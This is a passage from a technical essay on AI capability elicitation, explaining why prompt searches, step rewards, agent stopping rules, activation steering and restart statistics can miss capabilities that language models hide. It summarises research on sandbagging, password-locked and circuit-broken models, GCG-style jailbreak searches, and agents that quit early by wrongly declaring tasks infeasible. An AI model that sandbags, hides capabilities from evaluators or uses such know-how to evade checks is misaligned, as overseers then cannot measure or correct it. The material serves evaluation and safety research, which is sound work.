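Rescaling the scores doesn't solve this. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, GRPO, a popular training algorithm, in effect optimises something close to the arcsine of √p instead of p, the probability of success. At one success in 170,000, that function is about 200 times as steep as p itself, but a batch without successes still gives a gradient of zero.

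When successes are rare but do occur, the choice of update rule can affect whether training works. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small networks to reverse a sequence of tokens, with a reward only at the end. GRPO and another existing method stayed near chance, but the paper's new rule solved the task. It first works out how probable each sampled answer should become, then fits the network to those probabilities.

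### Using the text of failed attempts

Several recent methods for prompt search also use sampled answers, but have a language model write the prompts. *p1* (2026) rewards a system prompt by the share of correct answers that another model gives under it. On the ten-step task, nearly every prompt would get a reward of zero. In *RLPE* (2026), the prompt-writing model revises the current prompt using records of earlier attempts, each containing the question, the response and the score. A record can show that an attempt went wrong at step three, which the score alone does not.

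*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that rarely complete a task under the standard instruction. A vision-language model examines the failed attempts, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes other instructions. Some of the useful instructions are ungrammatical or have odd meanings. The method also trains the robot's control model on the results, so it mixes eliciting existing capabilities with teaching new ones.

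Searches that use language models to write prompts can also miss capabilities. Straznickas and colleagues point out that language models write a narrower range of prompts than a search with access to the weights can reach. For example, these searches would miss a password made of arbitrary tokens.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gets an early signal differently, by sampling answers from a model that shows the behaviour more readily and rewarding prompts that make those answers more likely under the target model. This works before the target model has ever shown the behaviour, but it relies on the other model's answers resembling ones the target could give.

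### Rewards for intermediate steps

The evaluator can also give a point for each completed step. In the ten-step task, about 45 attempts in a batch of 64 then score zero, 13 score one, 4 score two and about 2 score more. Nearly every batch gives the search a signal, and as the first step succeeds more often, more attempts reach the second.

However, the number of points is again a proxy for success. Suppose that with one prompt the model always completes six steps and then reaches a dead end, while with another it usually fails at the first step but completes the task once in a hundred attempts. The first prompt averages six points and the second far fewer, so the search settles on the first, which never works. A model that solves the task by a route the evaluator didn't think of may also get no points for its intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is an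 early account of this kind of failure in reinforcement learning, where a badly specified reward leads an agent to subvert its environment.

Geisler and colleagues did not specify how the model should reach the behaviour. Their judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they also had it score the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply. This works if the start of a reply already shows the behaviour. In a long calculation or a large program, it is often hard to tell whether a partial answer is correct so far, and *RAPID* (2025) gives this as a reason why rewarding individual steps may not be effective.

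Some methods estimate the value of a step automatically by having a model finish the task many times from before and after the step, then comparing the success rates. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used two of these methods to train a model with 1.5 billion weights to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. The graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never succeeded at the start of training. Both methods failed completely. When no attempt succeeds from either point, the difference in success rates is zero, so the step rewards gave the model nothing to learn from.

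Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to finish the task, with success rates of about 65 and 85 per cent. This raised the share of steps with a non-zero score to 50 to 60 per cent, but the trained model still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models solved the task too differently from the model in training.

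Mixing in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, did work without any change to the algorithm. The choice of easier graph mattered, because the model learned to check only two branches when the graphs had two branches of five nodes, and to look the answer up directly when they had five branches of two nodes. Neither strategy helped on the large graphs. An evaluator could try something similar in a prompt search by first optimising the prompt on short versions of a task, though a prompt that works for three steps may not help with ten.

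### Agents that give up too early

The ten-step calculation assumes that one mistake ends the attempt. If the model notices its mistakes and can try each step up to five times, it completes a given step with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, and completes all ten about 16 per cent of the time. Its skill at each step hasn't changed, but its success rate on the whole task is about 27,000 times higher. Results on long tasks can therefore depend heavily on whether the model keeps trying.

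In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) studied this with two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, working as agents on 41 software-security tasks. A program checks each task's 16 milestones. An agent that fully succeeds gets credit for all 16, even if it skipped some. The agents could take up to 2,000 turns, but in over 90 per cent of runs the agent stopped earlier, for example by declaring further progress infeasible.

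Kang and colleagues then changed what happened after the agent stopped. In one version, they told it to continue and had it summarise its work whenever the record grew too long. In another, the agent also wrote a summary after repeated stops, and had to record any milestone it considered impossible as one it had not yet found a way to reach. The table shows the share of milestones reached in at least one of three runs, on the 21 tasks that a stronger model had fully solved.

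| What happens when the agent stops | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| The agent continues | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| The agent continues, with extra summaries and "impossible" changed to "unproven" | 51.8% | 67.0% |

MiMo fully solved 23.8 per cent of these tasks with the last method, compared with none when its first stop ended the run. Neither result involved prompt search or training.

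The agents sometimes judged a milestone impossible and then reached it later in the same run. DeepSeek did so in 10.6 per cent of cases and MiMo in 13.7 per cent. The rates were about twice as high in comparable runs without the judgment, so the judgments carried some information, though Kang and colleagues caution that the tasks may have been harder in the runs where the agents made these judgments. In a separate test on DeepSeek, the average number of milestones fell from 6.65 to 6.14 without the relabelling and to 5.32 without the extra summaries.

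Under plain continuation, DeepSeek's average gain fell from 1.57 milestones between turns 101 and 200 to 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. The gains were also smaller on the tasks that the stronger model hadn't fully solved.

When a search scores prompts by running an agent, the rule for ending a run is effectively part of the objective. If each run lasts until the agent stops, a prompt that would have led to success at turn 400 if the agent had continued scores zero when the agent gives up at turn 60, and the search discards it.

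## Searches over activations that depend on the choice of edit

An evaluator who edits activations doesn't have to round anything to real tokens, and a single vector of a few thousand numbers may be enough to bring out a capability. But before the search starts, the evaluator has to choose the layer and token positions to edit, the form and size of the edit, and the example data for building or scoring it, and each choice excludes edits that might have worked.

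### Three edits along one direction

Let *h* be an activation and *v* a unit vector. The coordinate of *h* along *v* is h·v. Three common edits change this coordinate and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

| Edit | New activation | New coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h + αv | h·v + α |
| Remove the direction | h − (h·v)v | 0 |
| Set the coordinate | h − (h·v)v + tv | t |

Suppose a locked model's activations have a coordinate of −20 along some direction on one question and −40 on another, and the model answers a question well only when the coordinate is above 30. Removing the direction sets both coordinates to 0, which unlocks neither question. Adding 60 gives 40 and 20, which unlocks only the first. Setting the coordinate to 50 unlocks both. Adding 80 would also unlock both, but an evaluator who capped the added vector's length at 60 would not try it.

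### Layers where the same edit works or fails

Tan and colleagues give a simple explanation of why the layer matters. In a locked model, early layers shift the activation's coordinate along one direction to a value associated with underperforming. A later layer then combines that coordinate with the rest of the activation to produce the wrong answer. If an evaluator corrects the coordinate too early, later layers shift it back. If they correct it too late, the wrong answer is already in the rest of the activation, which the edit doesn't change.

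They tested this by setting the coordinate at one layer in 33 runs, on models locked by a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The edit recovered at least 70 per cent of the lost accuracy in 28 runs, and the median recovery was 96 per cent. In one Llama-3-8B model, the edit worked at any layer from 11 to 19.

The other runs show that an evaluator can miss part of the effect by editing a single layer. In one Qwen2.5-7B model, layers were still shifting the coordinate after the answer had begun to settle. Editing the best single layer recovered 44 per cent, editing five layers together 76 per cent, and editing all the tested layers 95 per cent. In one Mistral-7B model, about fifteen layers each changed both the coordinate and the answer a little, and editing all of them recovered only 16 per cent.

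Editing every layer isn't a safe default either, because it did worse than the best single layer in 11 of the 33 runs. In two Qwen models, recovery fell from about 100 per cent to 44 and 57 per cent.

Gradient descent can learn a vector that points in any direction, but the layer where the vector is applied still limits what it can do. If the model has already determined its answer by that layer, a fixed vector might push it towards option B, but it would do so on every question.

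In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to make Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, complete a prompt with "Paris" when the right answer was London. A steering vector at layer 22 changed the completions, but one at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. For facts like these, the middle layers already contained the relevant information, but not in a form that the model's output step could use directly. In another small model, steering refusals worked well at the middle layer. The experiment shows how a default layer can make a workable method look useless, although it forced a wrong answer rather than eliciting a capability.

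The best strength also depends on the layer. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched over layer and strength together, with 50 trials spread over all layers and nine strengths. Many combinations worked for some target behaviours, but for others a small change in layer or strength ruined the result. A coarse search that tests every fifth layer could easily miss such a narrow range.

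They found that good layers to edit tend to be those where the differences in activations between paired examples point in similar directions. Searching only the 15 best layers by this measure took about 40 per cent fewer trials, on average, to get within 5 per cent of the best score found. But for some behaviours the useful direction changes from question to question, so a direction averaged over many questions works poorly. These behaviours tended to need more trials and to end with lower scores.

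Robertson and colleagues conclude that a useful single direction often exists where earlier work reported that steering fails, but that it is hard to find. A failed search at one or two fixed layers is therefore weak evidence that no such direction exists.

### Setting a coordinate to its honest value

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) had compared elicitation methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* and concluded that activation steering fails. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, reached the opposite conclusion for multiple-choice questions by changing the form of the edit and choosing the layers more carefully. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Their method works as follows:

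1. Run the locked model on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation without the password from the average with it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *v*.
3. Compute the average coordinate along *v* when the password is present. This is the honest value *t*.
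4. Choose up to five layers one at a time, each time adding the layer that brings the locked model's answer probabilities closest to its honest ones.
5. On new questions without the password, set the coordinate to *t* at the chosen layers, at every token position.

Each layer gets the same *t* for every question, so the edit can't supply the answers. Because the method computes no gradients, its success shows only that a search of this form could find a working edit, not that a gradient search would have succeeded.

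Le and colleagues tested it on eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Setting the coordinate recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the accuracy gap, about as much as fine-tuning did. Zeroing the same coordinate recovered anywhere from 6 to 101 per cent. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | Recovery from setting the coordinate | Recovery from zeroing it |
|---|---|---|
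| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 101% |

An evaluator who had the right direction and layers but only tried zeroing would have missed nearly all of the hidden performance in Qwen2.5-32B.

The choice of layers mattered too. On Llama-3-8B, steering the five chosen layers recovered 100 per cent, steering five random layers 74 per cent, and steering all the candidate layers 45 per cent. Le and colleagues also ran the method on locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99 and 94 per cent on two Mistral models, so the earlier conclusion was too general. But it recovered only 44 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, which shows that steering can still fall well short.

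Results on coding were more mixed. Recovery was 92 to 105 per cent on three models specialised in programming, but 39 per cent on Qwen3-4B, a general model. The edit also made Qwen3-4B's code worse when it was given the password.

### A threshold between locked and honest

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate is about −28 when the model is locked and 68 when the password is present. Le and colleagues moved it from the locked value to the honest one in steps and measured accuracy along the way. If *m* is the fraction of the distance covered, the coordinate is

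−28 + 96m.

Accuracy stayed at the locked level at first, rose steeply around *m* = 0.61, where the coordinate is about 31, and then levelled off. The threshold was similar in three separately trained copies of the model. Zeroing the coordinate moves it only 29 per cent of the way across, which explains why zeroing has so little effect on this model.

In other models the honest value is close to zero, and zeroing can be enough. But across the eleven models, the size of the honest value only weakly predicted how well zeroing worked, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

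A threshold like this creates a flat region for any search that scores edits by accuracy, because an edit that covers 40 per cent of the distance scores no better than no edit. A loss based on the probability of the correct answer might start falling earlier, but Le and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether it would. The threshold also makes it risky to limit the vector's length. If an edit along this direction has to move the coordinate by about 59, a search that allows only 50 cannot find a working edit along it, even though the direction is right.

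Le and colleagues think additive steering failed in the earlier work because it neither fixes the coordinate nor reaches the honest value. That is plausible, but their main comparison doesn't include an additive vector of the right length. The earlier failures may therefore have come from the size of the edit more than from its form.

### Where the honest examples come from

The method needs only a few examples of the model performing honestly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction from a single pair of honest and locked examples recovered 91 per cent of the gap on average, and five pairs recovered all of it. The examples can come from a different task than the one being tested. A direction built from school science questions brought out answers that a model was withholding on a test of hazardous biology. Directions carried over less well between separately trained models, recovering 48 to 76 per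 cent.

The directions did not carry over between different ways of making a model underperform. Le and colleagues took a direction from models that a prompt had told to answer badly and used it on models with a fine-tuned lock. It recovered about 0 per cent of the lost performance. Using directions from the fine-tuned locks on the prompted models gave low and erratic recovery. Within either kind of lock, the matching direction recovered 96 to 104 per cent. Locks from reinforcement learning had yet another direction. An evaluator therefore can't expect the direction found in a toy lock to reveal why some other model is underperforming.

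This is a serious obstacle in practice because an evaluator who suspects a hidden capability may never have seen the model use it. Le and colleagues tried to find an edit without the password. They took the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability on science questions, with the model still locked, and used its direction for the edit. On the hazardous-knowledge test this recovered only about 28 per cent, while a direction found with the password recovered about 100 per cent. The two directions were nearly perpendicular. Le and colleagues used only one gradient, and a search that follows the gradient for many steps might have done better.

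The choice of token position can also make a search miss a capability. When Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models give wrong answers as a single letter, setting the coordinate recovered at least 95 per cent of the gap in three model families. They then trained models to underperform while writing out their answers freely, and the underperformance spread over many generated tokens. On three of the four models where this training worked, no edit recovered the capability without damaging the text. An evaluator who records activations only at the last token of the prompt may miss what happens later in the reply.

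### Circuit-broken models and fixed edits

The same edit that recovered 99 per cent on an ordinary password-locked model recovered −11 per cent on a circuit-broken one, so the edited model did worse than the locked one. The circuit-broken model still had the capability, since its accuracy with the password was within 4 percentage points of the original model's.

More flexible edits also failed. Le and colleagues fitted a map that turns locked activations into approximations of honest ones. It reproduced the honest coordinate along the key direction almost exactly but recovered nothing. They suggest that the later layers push the activations away again each time the model runs, which undoes any fixed edit made in earlier layers.

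A trained soft prompt recovered at most 2 per cent. If it had as many vectors as the password has tokens and was in the same place, it could have copied the password. In that case training missed a solution, and the low recovery reflects a limit of the search more than of the model.

Tan and colleagues later found an edit that unlocks circuit-broken models. At every layer, the attention mechanism stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses to retrieve information about that token when processing later ones. Tan and colleagues ran the model once on the password, saved these vectors, and inserted them into runs on questions without the password. This recovered 100 per cent on the circuit-broken versions of all three models they tested. Setting a coordinate at any single layer had failed on these models.

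Inserting the correct password's keys and values is equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, so it had to work. An evaluator who doesn't know the password can't do that. But vectors from wrong passwords in the same format worked about as well, and vectors from only the first few tokens recovered part of the capability. Those wrong passwords should therefore also work as ordinary prompts, which gives a search over tokens many more solutions than the one planted string.

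The success check can also overstate recovery in circuit-broken models. Le and colleagues edited one released by Hofstätter and colleagues, and first used a forced-choice score, which is based only on the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability. By this measure, setting the coordinate recovered 89 per cent. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35 per cent if only coherent answers were counted.

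The forced-choice score is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, because the edit was the same for every question and so couldn't have supplied the right letters. But the score is poor evidence that someone could use this edit to get readable help from the model. The released model also behaved very differently from the one that Le and colleagues built, so a result on one circuit-broken model may not hold for another.

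### Switching off attention heads

An evaluator can also edit individual attention heads within a layer. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for heads that behave differently when a model underperforms. They ran each model on the same 400 questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and one encouraging wrong answers. For each prompt, they measured which heads' outputs rose and fell together across the questions. They grouped the heads by their behaviour under the prompt asking for correct answers, then selected those that lost the most connections to their own group when the model underperformed.

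The simplest edit sets the output of these heads to zero at the last token of the prompt. Niyigaba and colleagues also trained a more flexible edit by gradient descent, using four correct examples. If *z* is a head's output, the edit replaces it with

gz + u(v·z),

where the number *g* and the vectors *u* and *v* are learned separately for each head. The search starts with *g* and *u* at zero, which is the same as switching the head off. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with four options per question, while the prompt encourages wrong answers.

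| Edit | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 27% |
| Switch off random heads | 22% | 27% |
| Switch off the selected heads | 53% | 65% |
| Train an edit on random heads | 55% | 50% |
| Train an edit on the selected heads | 71% | 70% |

Switching off random heads achieved nothing, but training an edit on random heads recovered a good deal, so the form of the edit can partly make up for a bad choice of location. The same kind of training still did 16 to 21 points better on the selected heads. An evaluator who tried only random heads would have underestimated both models without any sign that something was wrong.

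These models underperformed because a prompt told them to. On the password-locked and circuit-broken Mistral models, the method had to work without the password, so Niyigaba and colleagues used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. Here, those words were a phrase promising the correct answer. They selected the heads by comparing the model's activations with and without the prefilled words.

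Switching off those heads added at most 1.4 points to what prefilling or five worked examples in the prompt achieved alone. This may be because the selected heads were ones that prefilling had already affected. The trained edits did better on some models, but not on all of them:

| Locked model | Prefilling | Five examples | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57% | 58% | 52% |
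| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 61% | 27% | 57% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 25% | 28% | 39% |

On both base models, starting the reply with a few fixed words brought out more of the capability than gradient descent on the selected heads did. On the instruction-tuned circuit-broken model, the trained edit was clearly the best of the three methods. An evaluator who skipped the simpler methods because they had a gradient search would have reported too low a figure on half of these models.

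### Steering vectors without a target behaviour

To learn a steering vector, an evaluator normally needs correct answers or at least a description of the behaviour they suspect. Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, removed this requirement by searching for vectors that change the model's later activations as much as possible, whatever behaviour results. Mack adds a vector θ at an early layer. If Z(θ) is the activation at a chosen later layer with the vector and Z(0) the activation without it, the simplest version of the search maximises

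Σ ‖Z(θ) − Z(0)‖², summed over prompts and token positions, with ‖θ‖ = R.

The evaluator still has to choose the two layers, the token positions and the length R. If R is too small, the output doesn't change in any interesting way, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack usually found a range in between where the text was fluent but clearly different from the model's usual reply. With random vectors of the same length, the model mostly just rephrased that reply, so the gradient search made a difference.

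The objective has many local maxima, and different starting points lead to different ones. This is a problem for an ordinary search, but Mack uses it to find different behaviours. In one experiment, Qwen-1.8B answered arithmetic questions directly and got 11 per cent right. Of 32 learned vectors, 7 made it work through them step by step, and one of these raised accuracy to 63 per cent on questions with different numbers. The objective contained no correct answers, so this is stronger evidence of elicitation than a similar gain from a vector trained on solutions.

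To make the vectors more varied, Mack often required them to be perpendicular to one another, but this doesn't guarantee different behaviours. The 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* started from one vector found by Mack's method and constructed hundreds of others, all perpendicular, that had very similar effects. An evaluator could in principle try a batch of 32 perpendicular vectors and see the same behaviour 32 times. But a behaviour that so many directions can produce should be easier to find.

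Mack later reported that a faster version of the method found a vector that raised a password-locked mathematics model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 3 to 23 per cent. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a follow-up by Mack, instead trains a small network to approximate how a stack of ten or more layers responds to edits, and uses that network's input directions as steering vectors.

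Mack also tested the original method on planted behaviours. Two versions of Qwen-1.8B solved arithmetic problems normally, except that one pair of numbers made them say they loved cheese and another made them repeat a hostile phrase. Mack trained 100 vectors for each version on a single ordinary problem, and in both versions at least one vector brought out each planted behaviour. But Mack had tuned the settings by hand, and an evaluator who doesn't know what is hidden can't use the hidden behaviour to judge whether the settings are right.

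Mack trained the model to do something subtler, swapping addition and multiplication in its working when the problem contained a particular pair of numbers. No vector revealed this behaviour, even after Mack tried various settings and a more flexible kind of edit. This may be partly because the objective favours large changes in the later activations. Switching from arithmetic to cheese probably changes them a great deal, but using the wrong operation in otherwise normal working may change them very little.

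## Restarts, budgets and how much of the space was explored

With the default settings of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a GCG run makes 256,000 tests over 500 rounds. Twenty free tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ prompts, so the run tests at most about two in every 10⁸⁵. That fraction is almost no help in judging whether the search missed a working prompt.

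The five-token password from earlier shows why. A budget that can guarantee finding it when each correct token lowers the loss will almost certainly be too small when only the complete password does. The search tries the same tiny fraction of the strings in both cases, but in the first it learns more from each test about the strings it hasn't tried.

Zou and colleagues ran GCG separately on 100 requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat normally refuses, and found a working suffix for 56 per cent of them. So a search can succeed after testing a tiny fraction of the space. But a single suffix optimised on 25 requests together worked on 84 per cent of 100 other requests from the same collection. Many of the separate runs therefore probably missed a suffix that would have worked, although the joint search also used more compute.

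The count is also a poor measure of coverage because GCG tests very similar prompts. Every prompt in a batch differs from the current prompt in at most one of its 20 tokens, so the 256,000 tests cover only some of the one-token variations of at most 500 prompts.

GCG's failed tests don't establish how rare working prompts are in the whole space, because the algorithm chooses each batch based on the one before. If 256,000 prompts drawn uniformly at random all failed, an evaluator could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one prompt in 85,000 works. Even then, about 10⁸⁵ prompts could still work.

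### What failed restarts show

With a guided search, it makes more sense to count runs than prompts. Let *p* be the probability that a run from a random starting prompt succeeds. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* of them all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each restart independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 restarts will all fail 36 per cent of the time, and 100 restarts will all fail 0.6 per cent of the time.

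The evaluator doesn't know *p*, but can work out how large it could be before *n* straight failures become implausible. Setting the probability of those failures to 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n.

For 300 restarts, this is just under 1 per cent. The last column of the table shows how often the same number of restarts would miss a basin that only one random start in a million reaches.

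| Failed restarts | Prompts tested, at most | Upper bound on p (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256,000 | 95% | 99.9999% |
| 30 | 7.7 million | 9.5% | 99.997% |
| 300 | 77 million | 0.99% | 99.97% |
| 3,000 | 768 million | 0.10% | 99.7% |

A single failed run therefore shows hardly anything about *p*. It takes about three million restarts to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the one-in-a-million basin. At ten minutes each, they would take one machine about 57 years.

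The 95 per cent confidence level means that if *p* were 1 per cent or more, 300 straight failures would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that the capability is absent.

The bound also applies only to the search that the evaluator ran. PEZ and GBDA failed to force any of 100 strings out of Vicuna, each with sixteen random starts per string. Each optimiser's 1,600 failures put its average success rate per start below about 0.2 per cent, yet GCG forced out most of the same strings. More failed restarts of PEZ would have lowered its bound further without revealing that Vicuna could be made to produce most of the strings.

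Changing the objective or the way the starting points are chosen also changes *p*. If every run begins at the same prompt and only the random swaps differ, the bound applies only to runs from that prompt. If a language model writes the starting prompts, the bound applies to runs from the kind of prompts that model tends to write. An evaluator who varies the settings between runs can still use the formula, but the result bounds the average of *p* over those settings.

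Evaluators also have to trade off the budget for each run against the number of restarts. Suppose a run of 500 rounds succeeds 2 per cent of the time and a run of 5,000 rounds succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Ten short runs use as much compute as one long run, and at least one of them succeeds 18 per cent of the time, so restarting is better. But if no run can reach the solution in fewer than 1,000 rounds, the short runs will fail however many there are, and the bound calculated from their failures will look just as tight.

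### Estimating what the runs haven't found

The bound uses only the fact that every run failed, but where the runs ended is more informative. If 300 runs keep returning to the same ten results, the search has probably found most of what it can find, but probably not if nearly every run ends somewhere new.

Good-Turing estimation turns this into a number. If f₁ is the number of results that exactly one run produced, the estimated probability that the next run produces something new is

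f₁ / n.

If six results each appeared exactly once in 300 runs, Turing's estimator gives a 2 per cent chance that the next run will produce a new result. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code. I. J. Good published it in 1953.

The share of runs whose result appeared only once is a natural estimate of the chance that another run would find something new. One way to justify this is to set aside a run at random. Its result would be new to someone who had seen only the other runs exactly when none of them produced it, and the chance of picking such a run is that share.

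The estimate can be far off when there are few runs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n).

With 300 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed bound on the estimate's error is 30 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 260,000 runs. The guarantee covers every possible distribution of results, so typical errors are probably smaller, but an evaluator can't treat an estimate of 2 per cent as a firm limit.

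The guarantee assumes that the runs are independent draws from one distribution and that their number doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator who watches the estimate and stops when it looks low breaks the second condition. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the probability of unseen failures that stays valid whenever the tester stops. The 3/n bound, used when every run has failed, also stays valid. It is wrong only if the runs keep failing until 3/n falls below the true success rate, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

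The evaluator must also decide when two results count as the same. Two GCG runs will rarely end at the same twenty tokens, so if only identical prompts count as repeats, nearly every result is new and the estimate is close to 100 per cent. If all prompts that produce the same behaviour count as one result, the estimate for the same 300 runs may be close to zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found this effect when estimating how many prompt components a sampler had yet to produce. The estimates were higher when paraphrases counted as different components, and how finely the researchers distinguished components affected whether the supply seemed exhausted.

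After a failed search, the estimated chance that another restart will give a new result is mainly useful for deciding what to do next. A successful run would be a new result, so the chance of success can't be higher than the chance of a new result. If new results have become rare, more restarts of the same search are unlikely to help, and the evaluator should change the optimiser or the objective. But if very few starting points lead to the capability, the estimate will be low even though the model has it.

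### Bayesian stopping rules

Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1987), in *Bayesian stopping rules for multistart global optimization methods*, considered when to stop restarting a local search on a function with an unknown number of minima. The probability that a start leads to a given minimum equals the share of starting points in that minimum's basin. The searches are therefore like draws from an urn with an unknown number of colours in unknown proportions.

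A Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which describes what the evaluator believes before the first run. Boender and Rinnooy Kan treated every number of minima as equally probable, and every way of dividing the starting points among them as equally probable too. If *n* searches have found *w* different minima, the expected total number of minima is

w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2),

and the probability that the next search finds a new one is

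w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For 300 searches, the formulas give:

| Different minima found | Expected total | Chance that the next one is new |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 151 | 11% |
| 200 | 610 | 45% |
| 290 | about 10,800 | 94% |

The simplest rule is to stop once the expected total number of minima rounds to the number already found. If ten have been found, that takes 233 searches. Another rule is to stop when the basins found so far cover a chosen share of the starting points. Boender and Rinnooy Kan also derived four rules that weigh the effort of further searches against the loss from stopping too early.

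They tried those four rules on seven standard test functions, none with more than ten minima. The rules mostly worked, but on a function with ten minima, three of the four stopped the search before it had found them all. With the fourth, the search found them all but continued for about twice as long as necessary. Boender and Rinnooy Kan state that no such rule can guarantee that the search has found the best minimum if the number of minima is unknown. *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* (2007) offers three later rules, one of which also estimates the number of minima.

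The rules also work when starting points are drawn from any fixed distribution, as long as each basin's share is measured under that distribution. The prior is a bigger problem for capability searches. With eleven minima, it assigns a probability of only about one in 100,000 to a given basin having a share smaller than one in a million. In effect, the evaluator assumes that narrow triggers almost never occur. That may be reasonable for an engineering problem, but someone who locks a model with a password is deliberately creating a narrow basin.

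An example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose 300 runs end at ten different results, one of which appears 291 times and the other nine once each. Good-Turing estimation gives a 9/300, or 3 per cent, chance that the next run finds a new result. The Bayesian formula gives 0.1 per cent. It uses only the number of runs and the number of different results, so it would give the same answer if each result appeared 30 times. Boender and Rinnooy Kan note that the uniform prior is wrong for a user with specific information about the problem. An evaluator who suspects a hidden trigger has such information.

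### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An evaluator can also ask how probable an output is over a distribution of prompts, rather than whether a particular prompt produces it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem for outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. A sample of 65,536 random prompts will almost certainly produce neither an output with probability 10⁻¹⁰ nor one with probability 10⁻²⁰, so sampling can't distinguish them.

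They used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each model and distribution, they wanted to estimate how likely a given token was to be the model's top choice for the next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² prompts, or about 4.3 billion. They selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method roughly 65,536 runs of the model.

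One approach was importance sampling, which draws prompts from a second distribution where the output is more common and corrects for the change. If D(x) is the original probability of prompt *x* and Q(x) its probability under the new distribution, each prompt that produces the output counts as

D(x) / Q(x),

and each prompt that doesn't counts as zero. The average over prompts drawn from Q is an unbiased estimate of the original probability. For example, a prompt that Q makes a million times more common counts as one millionth of a success. Wu and Hilton built two versions that use gradients to find a good Q. One scores the tokens at each position separately. The other moves from prompt to prompt by single-token swaps and takes its proposals from an adaptation of GCG.

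The other approach needs no working prompt. The better of Wu and Hilton's methods of this kind records the model's final activations on random prompts and splits each one into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the output. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

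The table shows the average error, scored as 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, adapted from GCG | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

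Importance sampling did better, but it depends on finding prompts that work, so it can fail for the same reasons as any other search. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

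Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods on the same models and paid more attention to estimates of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, because their error measure is undefined at zero. An evaluator who doesn't know those probabilities can't make this adjustment. Without it, both kinds of importance sampling often found no working prompt for the rarest outputs and returned zero, which is the worst kind of error for a safety evaluation because it makes a rare behaviour look absent.

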